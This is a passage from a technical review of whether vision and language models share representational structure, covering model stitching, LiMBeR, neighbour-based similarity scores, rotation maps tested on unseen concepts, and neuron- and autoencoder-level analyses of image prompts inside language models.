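$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = TC^{+} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now exchange the targets for dogs and cars, so that pictures of dogs should produce "car" and pictures of cars should produce "dog":

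$$T' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = T'C^{+} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -4 & 1 \\ 0 & 4 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by the average dog vector $(4,1,0)$ gives $(0,4)$, the input for "car". For average pictures, the swapped assignment therefore fits as well as the correct one.

The exchanged projection is less robust for pictures that differ from the average. Suppose one car has the vector $(0, 0.5, 4)$. The correct projection sends it to $(0, 4.5)$, close to the input for "car". The exchanged projection sends it to $(2,3)$, which is closer to "car" than to its target, "dog". The entries of 4 and −4 in $W'$ separate dogs from wolves, but they also magnify every other difference in the same direction, which causes errors unless the clusters are tight enough.

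Smith and colleagues ran an experiment that closely matches this algebra. They cut a digit classifier in two and stitched it back together with every label moved up by one, so that pictures of 0 had to come out as 1. The stitched network did as well as the original when the cut was at a later layer, but lost some accuracy when it was at an early one. Every nonzero shift of the labels gave similar results. The labels could therefore be reassigned arbitrarily without losing accuracy only where the network had already separated the digits.

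Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity measure can't meaningfully compare representations with more dimensions than there are data points if it ignores every difference that an invertible linear map could remove. Likewise, LiMBeR's averages for 50 kinds of animal are far too few to constrain a linear map from BEIT's 1,024 dimensions.

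The two projections in the example treat wolves very differently when wolves are left out of training. Many matrices then fit dogs and cars exactly, and $TC^{+}$, where $T$ and $C$ now have two columns each, is the one with the smallest weights. With the correct targets, it sends the average wolf to about $(3.8, 0.9)$, which is 1 unit from the input for "wolf" and even closer to the input for "dog". With the exchanged targets, it sends the average wolf to $(0, 3.8)$, which is next to "car" and 5.5 units from "wolf". Both projections fit the training pictures perfectly, but only the one that preserves the relations places the unfamiliar animal near the other animals.

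Success with a concept that was absent from the training captions is much stronger evidence that the two networks share relations between concepts than good captions for familiar kinds of things, which are only weak evidence.

### From ten classes to open-ended captions

Several facts suggest that the lesson applies to captioning too. Like these experiments, LiMBeR uses frozen networks, a linear map that treats every position in the picture alike, and training on the final task. The noise result held for 1,000 classes as well as ten. The effect also extends to generating images. Smith and colleagues joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder that draws handwritten digits, and the pair turned clothes into recognisable digits. A language model may be even easier to steer, since Kuratov and colleagues could make one reproduce a lot of text from a single vector.

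A caption can require much more information than a class label. Choosing among ten classes takes only 3.3 bits, whereas a caption may have to convey a brown dog, a red ball and a beach in a combination that never occurred in training. Captioning would fail if the encoder assigned each whole scene to its own random cluster, because a new scene would have no cluster. The encoder must therefore represent the parts of a scene consistently, but a sum of arbitrary soft vectors, one for each concept, could still convey them.

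A better objection is that captions mention more concepts than the 1,025 that a linear map from BEIT's vectors can place freely. How much this limit matters depends on how often captions use the rarer concepts. The most common nouns account for much of a captioning score, and they would fit within the limit.

Where the two networks are joined may also matter. LiMBeR feeds vectors in before the language model's first layer. In the ImageNet classifier, noise clusters that entered at the first two blocks reached less than 5 per cent, although Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training would have helped. If language models behaved the same way, an arbitrary assignment would be hardest where LiMBeR makes its connection. But a transformer trained on text differs from an image classifier in many ways, and soft prompts work well at that position.

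The main objection stands despite these differences, because one working stitch from random clusters is enough to show that success doesn't prove similarity. Whether LiMBeR's projection in fact relies on an arbitrary code is a separate question, which the classifiers can't settle but a scrambled encoder could. To build one, researchers might shift all the dog pictures' vectors so that their average lands where the bus average was, shift the bus pictures' vectors by the same amount in the opposite direction, and leave the captions unchanged.

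### Stricter tests

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, blame the way researchers usually train the stitch. If $f(x)$ is the sender's vector for a picture $x$ and $g(x)$ is the vector that the receiver would compute for itself, direct matching chooses the linear map $M$ that minimises the average of

$$\lVert M f(x) - g(x) \rVert$$

Direct matching trains the connecting map to reproduce the receiving network's own vectors and ignores the labels. Task-loss matching, the usual method and the one LiMBeR uses, trains the map only to produce correct outputs.

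Balogh and Jelasity's simplest check compared the layers of a single network, where every layer should be most similar to itself. Direct matching passed every time. Task-loss matching passed 64 per cent of the time for a convolutional network and 24 per cent for a small vision transformer. To find out why, they trained detectors to recognise vectors that a layer would not normally receive. The detectors could often separate the output of task-loss stitches almost completely from the receiver's normal vectors, even where the stitched network's accuracy was excellent. This supports the hacking explanation that Hernandez and colleagues could not confirm, and resembles Bailey et al.'s finding that soft prompts lie in different regions from ordinary words.

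Direct matching is a better test but not a complete one. Networks stitched this way identified the corresponding layer in a separately trained transformer only 12 per cent of the time. The algebra above can also produce a false match. If a receiver's vectors have collapsed into one tight cluster per class, $T$ can contain the cluster averages, and $TC^{+}$ will map random noise almost exactly onto them. Only the variation within each class would then reveal that the input was noise.

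LiMBeR has a more basic problem, because GPT-J has no vectors of its own for a photograph. The nearest substitute would be its vectors for the caption. Park and colleagues took a step toward this by training a projection to associate a picture and its caption with the same vocabulary words.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, add a test of whether both networks ignore the same differences between inputs. For every training picture, they adjust random noise until the sender gives it almost the same vector as the picture, though the receiver can give the two quite different vectors. They then train the stitch on these artificial inputs so that the stitched network matches the receiver's own response to them, and test it on real pictures. If both networks ignore the same differences, this works about as well as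 ordinary training. Otherwise, the receiver responds differently to the artificial inputs than to the pictures they were made from, and the stitch learns the wrong map.

Athanasiadis and colleagues applied their stricter test to a sender network that had learned to classify photographs from coloured pixels planted in them. Under ordinary stitching, its deep layers scored as highly similar to those of a classifier trained on normal photographs. Under the stricter test, the similarity fell to chance, but it fell much less for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They tested only image classifiers, and their method requires both networks to accept the same inputs, which an image encoder and a text-only language model do not.

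*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that stitching often works from one network to another but not in reverse, because one of them has discarded information that the other keeps. It recommends testing both directions before calling two networks similar. LiMBeR tests only the direction from the image encoder to the language model.

In November 2026, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, combined a much more restrictive map with unfamiliar test items. They gave one language model, the recipient, a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is". From a second model, the donor, they took the internal vector at the word "France", converted it, and put it in place of the recipient's vector at "Germany". The transfer counted as a success if the recipient now answered "Paris". The conversion was

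$$\hat{z}_B = \mu_B + sR(z_A - \mu_A)$$

where $z_A$ is the donor's vector, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average vectors, $R$ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and $s$ is a single scaling factor. They calculated $R$ and $s$ by formula from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall, without any training on the answers.

Such a map can't stretch one direction more than another. In the example with dogs, wolves and cars, it could not swap the dog and car targets, because it would have to stretch the distance between dogs and wolves from 1 to 5.7 while slightly shrinking the distance between dogs and cars. This restriction would rule out little if all subjects were about equally far apart, because a rotation could then match them in any order. Cheng and colleagues also tested the map on subjects they had left out when fitting it, which is a stronger safeguard.

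Across 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41 per cent. Inserting the recipient model's own vector for "France" succeeded 55 per cent of the time, so 55 per cent is a fairer maximum to compare against than 100. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2 per cent. More flexible maps rarely did better, and a small trained nonlinear network did significantly worse in 11 of the 20 pairs. If the two models had arranged countries and authors in unrelated ways, a rotation fitted to some subjects should have failed on the rest.

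This is much better evidence of shared relations than a good caption, but all the models in the test had learned from text. An image encoder does not share that source with a language model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the approach to pictures. A rotation fitted on words also carries over to image classifiers trained without text.

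## Whether image and text representations match before anyone connects them

Good captions aren't enough to show whether two models already shared relations between concepts, so researchers also compare the models without using the language model's loss. They run photographs through an image encoder and the matching captions through a language model, record one vector for each photograph and caption, and compare the two sets of vectors. This is a cleaner test of claim 3, that concepts stand in the same relations in both spaces, because no later layers can turn a small difference into the right word and the simplest comparisons need no map.

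### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour score when they proposed the Platonic hypothesis. For each item $i$, let $N_k(i)$ be the $k$ items whose image vectors are closest to its own, and $M_k(i)$ the $k$ items whose text vectors are closest. With $n$ items, the score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k(i) \cap M_k(i)|}{k}$$

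Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector is a single number. An image encoder places a wolf at 0, a dog at 1, a cat at 3, a lorry at 9 and a bus at 10. A language model places the wolf at 0, the cat at 3, the dog at 4, the bus at 9 and the lorry at 11. With $k = 2$, the neighbours are:

| Item | Nearest two in images | Nearest two in text | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | dog, cat | cat, dog | 1 |
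| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Lorry | bus, cat | bus, dog | 0.5 |
| Bus | lorry, cat | lorry, dog | 0.5 |

The score is 0.8, and two unrelated spaces would average $k/(n-1)$, or 0.5. With $k = 1$ the score drops to 0.6, because the image encoder puts the dog next to the wolf and the language model puts it next to the cat. Both spaces separate animals from vehicles, but they differ in which animals are closest to each other. The bus has an animal among its two neighbours only because the collection contains no third vehicle.

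Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, set $k = 10$, and reported the score for the best-matching pair of layers. Their score of 0.16 means that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Better language models scored higher, which Huh and colleagues took as a sign of convergence.

### Similarity that comes from size

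*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two ways in which larger networks can score higher without being more alike. One comes from the length of the vectors. Take $n$ items and give each a random image vector of $d_x$ numbers and an unrelated text vector of $d_y$ numbers, all with variance 1. The squared covariances between the two sets add up, on average, to

$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

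and not to zero. The similarity measure CKA depends on this sum, so its chance level rises with the length of the vectors. Neighbour scores are much less affected, since their chance level depends only on $k$ and $n$.

The other comes from choosing the best pair of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, while networks with 40 and 80 layers have 3,200. The highest of 3,200 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

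To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of layers. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, CKA and other measures of overall geometry mostly stopped rising with model size. Neighbour scores still showed significant agreement between vision and language, but the distances between neighbours did not agree. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

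*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found a similar weakness. Its measure counted a shared neighbour in full only if the neighbour's cosine similarity was also close in the two spaces. Even at a loose tolerance, agreement fell to about 84 per cent of its original level, and stricter tolerances lowered it further.

A linear projection could still connect two spaces whose distances differ, but a rotation could not do so exactly.

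### From a thousand pictures to millions

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are the closest 1 per cent, which may be a fairly loose group. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with much larger collections. With the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The lower scores are still far above chance, but pairs of language models or pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when the collection grew in the same way.

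The score between images and text stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent. The two kinds of model therefore share mostly coarse structure. In a dense collection, the nearest picture to a photograph of a car might show another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption might name the same model of car in any pose. The nearest neighbours can therefore be different items even when both are sensible.

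This also explains an apparent conflict with the Aristotelian result, in which "local" agreement survives a correction but much of the global trend does not. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours among about a thousand items already form a coarse neighbourhood, so the agreement that survived was coarse too.

Some of the fall could reflect what captions leave out. A language model can't group cars by pose if the captions don't mention it. Koepke and colleagues therefore had Gemini, a model that accepts images, write descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. They ranked all pairs of photographs by distance in each space and correlated the rankings. Agreement between vision and language rose with description length up to 100 to 250 words, then levelled off at 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. With CKA, a measure that depends mainly on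 a few broad directions of variation, the figure was 83 to 92 per cent. When they kept only the three strongest directions in each space, the rank correlation was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

They found that among photographs of a single ImageNet class, agreement between vision and language models reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models. Image and text representations therefore seem to share some structure finer than broad categories, at least when the text describes each photograph at length.

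The trend for alignment to rise with better language models also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 models on the original 1,024 items. They fitted a line relating alignment to reasoning and knowledge test scores for the models in the original study, then used it to predict alignment for the newer models. The predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average, with $R^2$ between −1.75 and −0.58. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability ($R^2$ of 0.30 and 0.49). Among a million items, the trend disappeared when alignment was measured with the ten nearest neighbours but returned with the nearest 1 per cent.

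Another difficulty is that a picture can have many good captions and a caption can fit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues used data with 11 generated captions for each photograph, or 12 generated pictures for each caption, and the usual neighbour scores fell as they added the extra items one at a time. Much of the drop comes from the score itself. When a caption has several pictures, each picture's closest neighbours become the other pictures of that caption, and the text side has no matching group. Koepke and colleagues treat this effect as a flaw in the measure.

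He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, got the opposite result by averaging the extra items. They fitted a regularised linear regression from one space to the other on 1,000 COCO photographs and measured how well it predicted held-out vectors. Averaging the vectors of several captions for one picture improved the predictions up to about ten captions, and averaging those of several generated pictures for one caption helped up to about seven. Averaging did not help when the researchers shuffled the pairs. It probably works because it cancels details specific to one wording or viewpoint and keeps what the captions or pictures have in common.

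He and colleagues also found that the match goes beyond broad topics. In pairs of pictures generated from the same prompt, the ones people preferred aligned better with the text. Turning photographs grey hardly changed the alignment, while removing either the objects or their background lowered it.

### Rotations tested on unseen concepts

Neighbour scores show that two spaces agree to some extent, but not whether one simple map could carry a new concept from one space to the right place in the other. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2024) fitted a map on some concepts and tested it on others. A map that had only learned an arbitrary code for the training concepts should fail this test. Lazaridou and colleagues took a similar approach to retrieving words from pictures in 2014, with smaller models and more practical aims.

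Li and colleagues allowed only a rotation, possibly with a reflection. If the columns of $A$ are the image vectors of the training concepts and the columns of $B$ their word vectors, the best-fitting rotation minimises

$$\lVert RA - B \rVert_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^{\top}R = I$$

where the subscript $F$ means that all squared differences are added up before taking the root. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Decompose $BA^{\top}$ into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation, written $U \Sigma V^{\top}$. Dropping the stretches gives $R = UV^{\top}$. The calculation uses pairs of pictures and words but no captioning loss. The researchers first reduced the larger space to the dimension of the smaller one.

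They represented each concept by the average vector of at least 100 pictures, and each word by its average vector across Wikipedia sentences. The main test used 5,942 ImageNet classes, excluding the 1,000 that the vision models had been trained on. They fitted the rotation on 70 per cent of the classes. For each remaining class, they rotated the image vector and checked whether a correct name was among the 100 nearest words in a vocabulary of 79,059.

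The table gives the percentage of unseen concepts that passed, averaged over the groups that Li and colleagues report. MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, much as BEIT did, and never received labels. ResNet152 learned from class labels.

| Language model | Parameters | MAE | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 0.3 billion | 38 | 46 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 43 | 52 |
| LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 52 | 63 |
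| OPT | 30 billion | 56 | 64 |

Random guessing would succeed 0.15 per cent of the time. Shuffling the links between words and their vectors gave 0.11 per cent, and matching only on word length and frequency gave 0.6 per cent. These four language models differ in design and training text as well as size, but larger models also did better within each family.

MAE's result is hard to explain unless image and text representations have similar relations between concepts. MAE was trained without words or labels, the map could only rotate the representations, and it was fitted on concepts other than the ones tested.

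The match was still loose. Even the best pair of models ranked the exact word first for only about one concept in twenty, and Li and colleagues describe a neighbourhood of 100 words as roughly a coarse class of meaning. A random split also probably leaves most unseen concepts with close relatives in the training set, and placing an unfamiliar bird among other birds requires much less agreement between the two representations than identifying which bird it is.

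The pass rate varied with the kind of concept. With ResNet152 and OPT, words with one meaning passed 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for words with four or more meanings. Rare words passed more often than common ones (64 per cent against 25), perhaps because common words tend to have more senses, and averaging blurs these together. Concepts whose pictures looked alike passed 71 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for those with the most varied pictures.

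The rotation fitted on nouns alone also worked for other parts of speech. The right verb was among the nearest 100 words in 61 per cent of cases, though it was never the nearest, and the right adjective was among them in 57 per cent. That test had only 1,690 candidate words, so chance was as high as 8 per cent.

### Matching without any pairs

Li and colleagues noted that the evidence would be stronger if someone could find the rotation without knowing which picture goes with which word, but the existing methods they tried failed. In 2025, Schnaus and colleagues matched small sets of class averages using only their pairwise distances. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues extended the idea to individual pictures and captions from separate collections.

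Their method starts by grouping the image vectors into 30 clusters and the text vectors into another 30. It then searches for the pairing of clusters under which the distances and directions within one space best resemble those within the other, as measured by CKA. It repeats this on 30 random samples and combines the results into a rough first map. It then alternates between pairing images with captions under the current map and computing the best rotation for those pairs.

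This procedure could not produce an arbitrary code, because its only information about where a picture should go is the arrangement of each collection.

For each picture, the researchers measured the share of captions that landed closer to it than its own caption did. Random matching gives 0.5 and perfect matching gives 0. Across 21 pairings of vision and language models on COCO, the average was 0.154, so in a set of 1,000 captions, about 154 would be closer than the right one. CLIP, which had learned from captioned images, scored 0.0006. The score was 0.236 when the pictures came from COCO and the captions from another dataset, so the method wasn't just recovering hidden pairs.

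On average, the maps put 47 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-10 into the right one of its ten named classes. Pairs of models with higher CKA were consistently easier to match, and the same held for data from medicine, chemistry, astronomy and other sciences.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, reran the procedure with DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, and got 0.018 on COCO and 83 per cent on CIFAR-10. When they scrambled the text vectors in a way that kept each number's overall distribution but destroyed the arrangement, the method's performance fell to chance.

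The method is fragile, however. With most text encoders, including CLIP's own, it found the exact caption for at most 0.3 per cent of test pictures when given about 15,000 pictures and 15,000 unrelated captions from another collection, Flickr. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that two spaces differ. Schnaus and colleagues also say they can't yet tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough for the method to work.

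### A map into the input space

The text vectors in most of these studies come from inside a language model, after its layers have processed a whole caption or sentence. LiMBeR projects image vectors into the model's input embedding space, before any layer has added context. Image vectors could therefore match text vectors from inside the model without matching those at the input.

In *SITTA*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2023) mapped pictures directly into the input space of Llama, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They took the COCO training captions, dropped uninformative words such as "the", and used ordinary least squares to fit a linear map from each picture's vector to the vectors of its caption's tokens in Llama's embedding table. The fit took about three minutes on a CPU and did not use the language model's layers.

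To caption a new picture, they mapped its vector, looked up the eight nearest tokens and gave these to Llama as text, followed by "A picture of". For a photograph of a living room, the tokens included "room", "chair", "book" and several versions of "TV". They generated captions with the tokens in 40 different orders and used CLIP to choose the one that best fitted the picture.

SITTA's captions scored 65.1 on COCO, and 61.4 when the map was restricted to a rotation. LiMBeR scored 54.9 with a CLIP encoder. The comparison favors SITTA because it learned its map from COCO captions, which resemble the test captions, and used CLIP to help choose the answer. SITTA also gave Llama ordinary words, so its captions don't show how a language model handles vectors that match no token.

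The fact that a rotation did only slightly worse is more informative, because it suggests that distances between CLIP's vectors roughly match distances between token vectors. With few captioned pictures, the rotation found relevant tokens better than least squares did. But CLIP had learned from captions, which may explain the match. Paischer and colleagues also tested BEIT at finding tokens, and found that encoders trained with captions did only slightly better than those trained on images alone. The tests used new pictures but no words missing from the training captions, so familiar words could account for much of the success.

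### A theorem and a captioner built on one rotation

Balestriero and LeCun studied when separately trained encoders must match, focusing on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to give similar vectors to two related inputs, while a second term in the loss keeps all the vectors from becoming the same.

Their theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states. Each kind of data $m$, such as pictures or text, shows a state $z$ as an observation $g_m(z)$, and no two states look the same. Training draws pairs of related states and gives their observations similar vectors. If every kind of data uses the same distribution of pairs, and if the best encoder is unique apart from a rotation, then the best encoders $f_m$ all satisfy

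$$f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m h(z)$$

where $h$ is one shared representation of the world and $Q_m$ is a rotation. The proof is short. Each observation identifies exactly one state, so training on pictures and training on text are the same problem with the inputs renamed, and they have the same solution.

When the pairs differ, the theorem no longer applies, but for one type of JEPA the error is limited. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be matrices that record how strongly each kind of data links each pair of states, and let $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ be the resulting encoders, each with $k$ outputs. Then

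$$\min_Q \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Phi_1(z) - Q\Phi_2(z) \rVert^2} \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\delta}\,\lVert K_1 - K_2 \rVert_F$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the eigenvalues of $K_2$ that separate the $k$ directions the encoder keeps from those it drops. The spaces match well if the two kinds of data link the same states and the gap is large.

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions. Assuming that pictures and text link the same states is close to assuming that both organise the world alike. Real captions also omit most of a picture, so many states share a caption. BEIT and GPT-J don't meet the theorem's conditions either. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction resembles a JEPA whose related inputs are the start of a text and its continuation. These inputs share an author's wording as well as a subject, so Balestriero and LeCun expect language models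 to match vision only partly. The theorem is therefore more useful for building matching encoders than for predicting whether existing ones match.

Following that recipe, they trained a 109-million-parameter text encoder to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same web image, using text from 940 million images. On the 1,024 Wikipedia items, its neighbour score with DINOv2 was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger. Another 109-million-parameter encoder, trained to predict the next token in the same text, scored 0.111.

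The comparison with Qwen is weaker evidence than it looks, because an image captioner wrote two of the three descriptions of each image. The captioner uses CLIP, so its text carries information from captioned pictures. In a smaller experiment, the full set of descriptions gave a score of 0.107. Replacing the captioner's text with a paraphrase written by a text-only model lowered the score to 0.060, barely above the 0.055 that the web text gave with ordinary masking. The encoder never received a pixel, but the grouping of descriptions by image also gave it information about images. The score also comes from the small collection on which Koepke and colleagues found that ten neighbours measure only coarse agreement. A further training run with a different setting reached just 0.121.

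The comparison with next-token prediction on identical text is sounder. It shows that the training objective affects how well a text encoder matches vision.

Balestriero and LeCun also built a captioner that connects images to text through one rotation. The language model Qwen2.5-1.5B writes the captions. They trained it further on captions from Flickr and COCO, without the pictures. The text encoder turned each caption into a vector, they added random noise, and a small nonlinear network converted the result into ten soft-prompt vectors, from which Qwen learned to reproduce the caption. To describe a photograph, they replaced the caption's vector with a rotated image vector from DINOv2 and DINOv3, which had learned from images alone. They fitted the rotation on about 30,000 captioned Flickr photographs.

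The system scored 83.8 on COCO (0.838 on the paper's scale). This score can't be compared with LiMBeR's because Qwen was not frozen and had learned to write in the style of COCO captions. The map also reduces 5,120 numbers to 384, so it discards directions as well as rotating, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Controls on the map are more useful. In an earlier version of the captioner, replacing the fitted rotation with a random one cut the COCO score from 66.8 to 3.8. In a later version, a rotation and an unrestricted linear map were both fitted on Flickr. The unrestricted map did slightly better there, but it scored 63.5 on COCO, compared with 80.2 for the rotation. A nonlinear map scored 58.5. The rotation may have done better partly because it has fewer adjustable weights and so less room to overfit, but it could not transfer this well if the image and text representations were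 arranged in unrelated ways. Even a map found without any image-text pairs scored 15.8 on Flickr, compared with 2.8 for a random map and 43.0 for one fitted on pairs.

The spaces still matched only roughly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between a rotated DINOv2 vector and its caption's vector. The researchers had to train Qwen with noise almost twice as long as the vector to prepare it for this mismatch.

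### How much of claim 3 holds

The evidence supports claim 3 for broad relations. Networks trained separately on pictures and on text tend to place wolves nearer to dogs than to buses. The strongest support comes from Li and colleagues' results on unseen concepts and from the maps that Schnaus and colleagues found without image-text pairs, since neither result could come from an arbitrary code. Support is much weaker for finer relations, such as whether a wolf is closer to a husky or to a fox, and the neighbour scores among millions of items suggest that image and text models often represent these relations differently.

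That makes it hard to defend the strong form of the shared-structure view, which holds that the two spaces are the same apart from a linear map. It also removes one possible argument for the soft-prompt view, namely that vision and language models have no common arrangement for a projection to use.

These studies don't establish whether LiMBeR's projection uses this match, since none of them compared BEIT with GPT-J's table of token vectors. Researchers could test this by fitting a rotation between those two spaces without the captioning loss, then checking whether LiMBeR's trained matrix sends unfamiliar animals to the same regions as the rotation does.

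## Where inside the language model image vectors come to resemble text

Two models can arrange broad concepts in similar ways even if the projection between them doesn't use that similarity. To see what the projection does, researchers have traced its output through the layers of the language model. The simplest shared-structure view predicts that image prompts resemble text from the start, so the vector for an image patch showing a dog enters the model close to the vector for "dog" or a related word. The simplest soft-prompt view predicts that the input vectors start far from those of any word and that later layers make them resemble words.

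Neither prediction has to hold. A projection could preserve the relations between concepts while placing them all in a region of embedding space that no word occupies. A learned code could also end up near words, since the model already responds usefully to those positions. The evidence is therefore most directly relevant to claim 4, that the language model handles image prompts with the features it uses for text.

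### Unreadable inputs and neurons that write words

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied the version of LiMBeR that connects BEIT to GPT-J. For 1,000 COCO photographs, they found the five tokens in GPT-J's table closest to each projected vector and scored how well they fitted the picture. These tokens fitted no better than tokens found the same way from 1,000 random vectors, with average CLIPScores of 19.17 for the image prompts and 19.22 for the random vectors. Image prompts also did no better than random vectors when the researchers compared the tokens with human captions instead of pictures. By comparison, GPT-J's captions had a CLIPScore of 23.62, and nouns from human captions 27.89. These scores are on a smaller scale than those in the LiMBeR paper.

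GPT-J captioned a photograph of a snowboarder on a slope "A person jumping on the ice". The tokens nearest to the vector for one patch of the image were "vanilla", "Poc", "Heritage", "Tarant" and "bridge". Soft prompts for text tasks are often just as unreadable and still work. This image prompt clearly conveyed something too, so Schwettmann and colleagues looked for where GPT-J turns the prompt into words.

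They searched among GPT-J's neurons. Each layer contains a small network that computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{in}} h)$$

where $h$ is the vector at one position, GELU is a fixed nonlinear function and $m$ is what the network adds to that vector. The neurons are the 16,384 numbers between the two matrices. An active neuron pushes the vector along its own fixed direction, stored in $W_{\text{out}}$. Multiplying that direction by GPT-J's output matrix shows which words the neuron makes more likely. To rank the neurons for a caption, the researchers calculated

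$$g = z\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's value before the nonlinear function and $y_c$ is the model's score for $c$, the first noun in the caption. This roughly estimates how much the score would drop without the neuron.

One neuron in layer 14 responds to pictures of horses and promotes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the top-ranked neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. In all 12 object categories examined, the neurons' activity matched the object's outline better than the activity of random neurons from the same layers did.

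The words these neurons promote often match the picture only loosely. About half of the top neurons promoted mostly English words. When the best-scoring of these was chosen for each picture, their words averaged 23.43 on CLIPScore, almost as high as full captions. Neurons paired with the wrong pictures scored 21.74, so the correct pairing adds less than 2 points. For one photograph, 15 of the 20 highest-ranked entries came from a single patch, where different neurons promoted words for kittens, birds, aircraft, boats and islands.

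Switching neurons off had a clearer effect. Disabling the 6,400 top-ranked neurons, about 1.4 per cent of the total, cut the probability of the caption's noun by 80 per cent on average. Disabling 6,400 random neurons from the same layers left it largely unchanged. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because $g$ ranks neurons by their estimated effect on that same noun. Still, GPT-J developed these neurons by training on text alone, without any adjustment for images, so the caption depends heavily on a small share of the neurons GPT-J already had for producing words.

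This only partly supports claim 4. A neuron that promotes the word "horses" might not respond when "horse" appears in a sentence, and it would have to do both to count as a shared feature for horses.

It is also unclear how much linguistic supervision the encoder had. Schwettmann and colleagues describe BEIT as having none, but they also say that its captions are on par with CLIP's. In LiMBeR, the BEIT fine-tuned on class labels produced captions roughly on par with CLIP's, but the one trained on images alone did not.

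### Text features in the later layers

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) looked for a language model's text features in its image vectors. They kept a CLIP encoder and the language model Gemma-2-2B frozen and trained a linear layer between them, first on 595,000 captioned pictures and then on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. Other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma's internal vectors for text. These autoencoders should be able to break image vectors down into a few features only if Gemma represents pictures much as it represents text.

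The team used three measures at each of Gemma's 26 layers. Let $h_i$ be the vector at image position $i$, $\hat h_i$ the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $a_i$ the number of features active at that position out of $D$. For $N$ positions, the first two measures are

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2, \qquad S=\frac{1}{ND}\sum_i a_i$$

$E$ is the reconstruction error, which is high when text features can't reproduce the vector. $S$ is the share of features that are active. Text activates few features at a time, so a high $S$ suggests that the autoencoder is representing unfamiliar input poorly.

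The third measure tests whether the active features have the right meaning. Venhoff and colleagues discarded features that fire on a large share of pictures or texts, then took the three strongest remaining features for each picture. They asked GPT-4o whether the written description of any of these features strongly matched something in the picture. For comparison, they gave Gemma the same information in words.

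All three measures converged around layer 18. In earlier layers, the text features reconstructed the image vectors poorly, and the features' descriptions matched the pictures less often. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the encoder's output is fundamentally misaligned with the early layers, even though the projection feeds into the first layer.

The connected model performed well enough that its inner workings are worth studying. The table compares it with three systems that trained more than a linear layer. Both LLaVA systems also trained the language model, and InstructBLIP used a larger connector and far more data. MME tests perception and reasoning, LLaVA-Bench tests conversation and description, GQA contains questions that take several steps of reasoning, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture.

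| Benchmark | CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, both frozen | LLaVA-v1-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME, reasoning | 291.4 | 243.6 | 302.1 | 254.3 |
| MME, perception | 920.2 | 832 | 1,506.2 | 1,137.1 |
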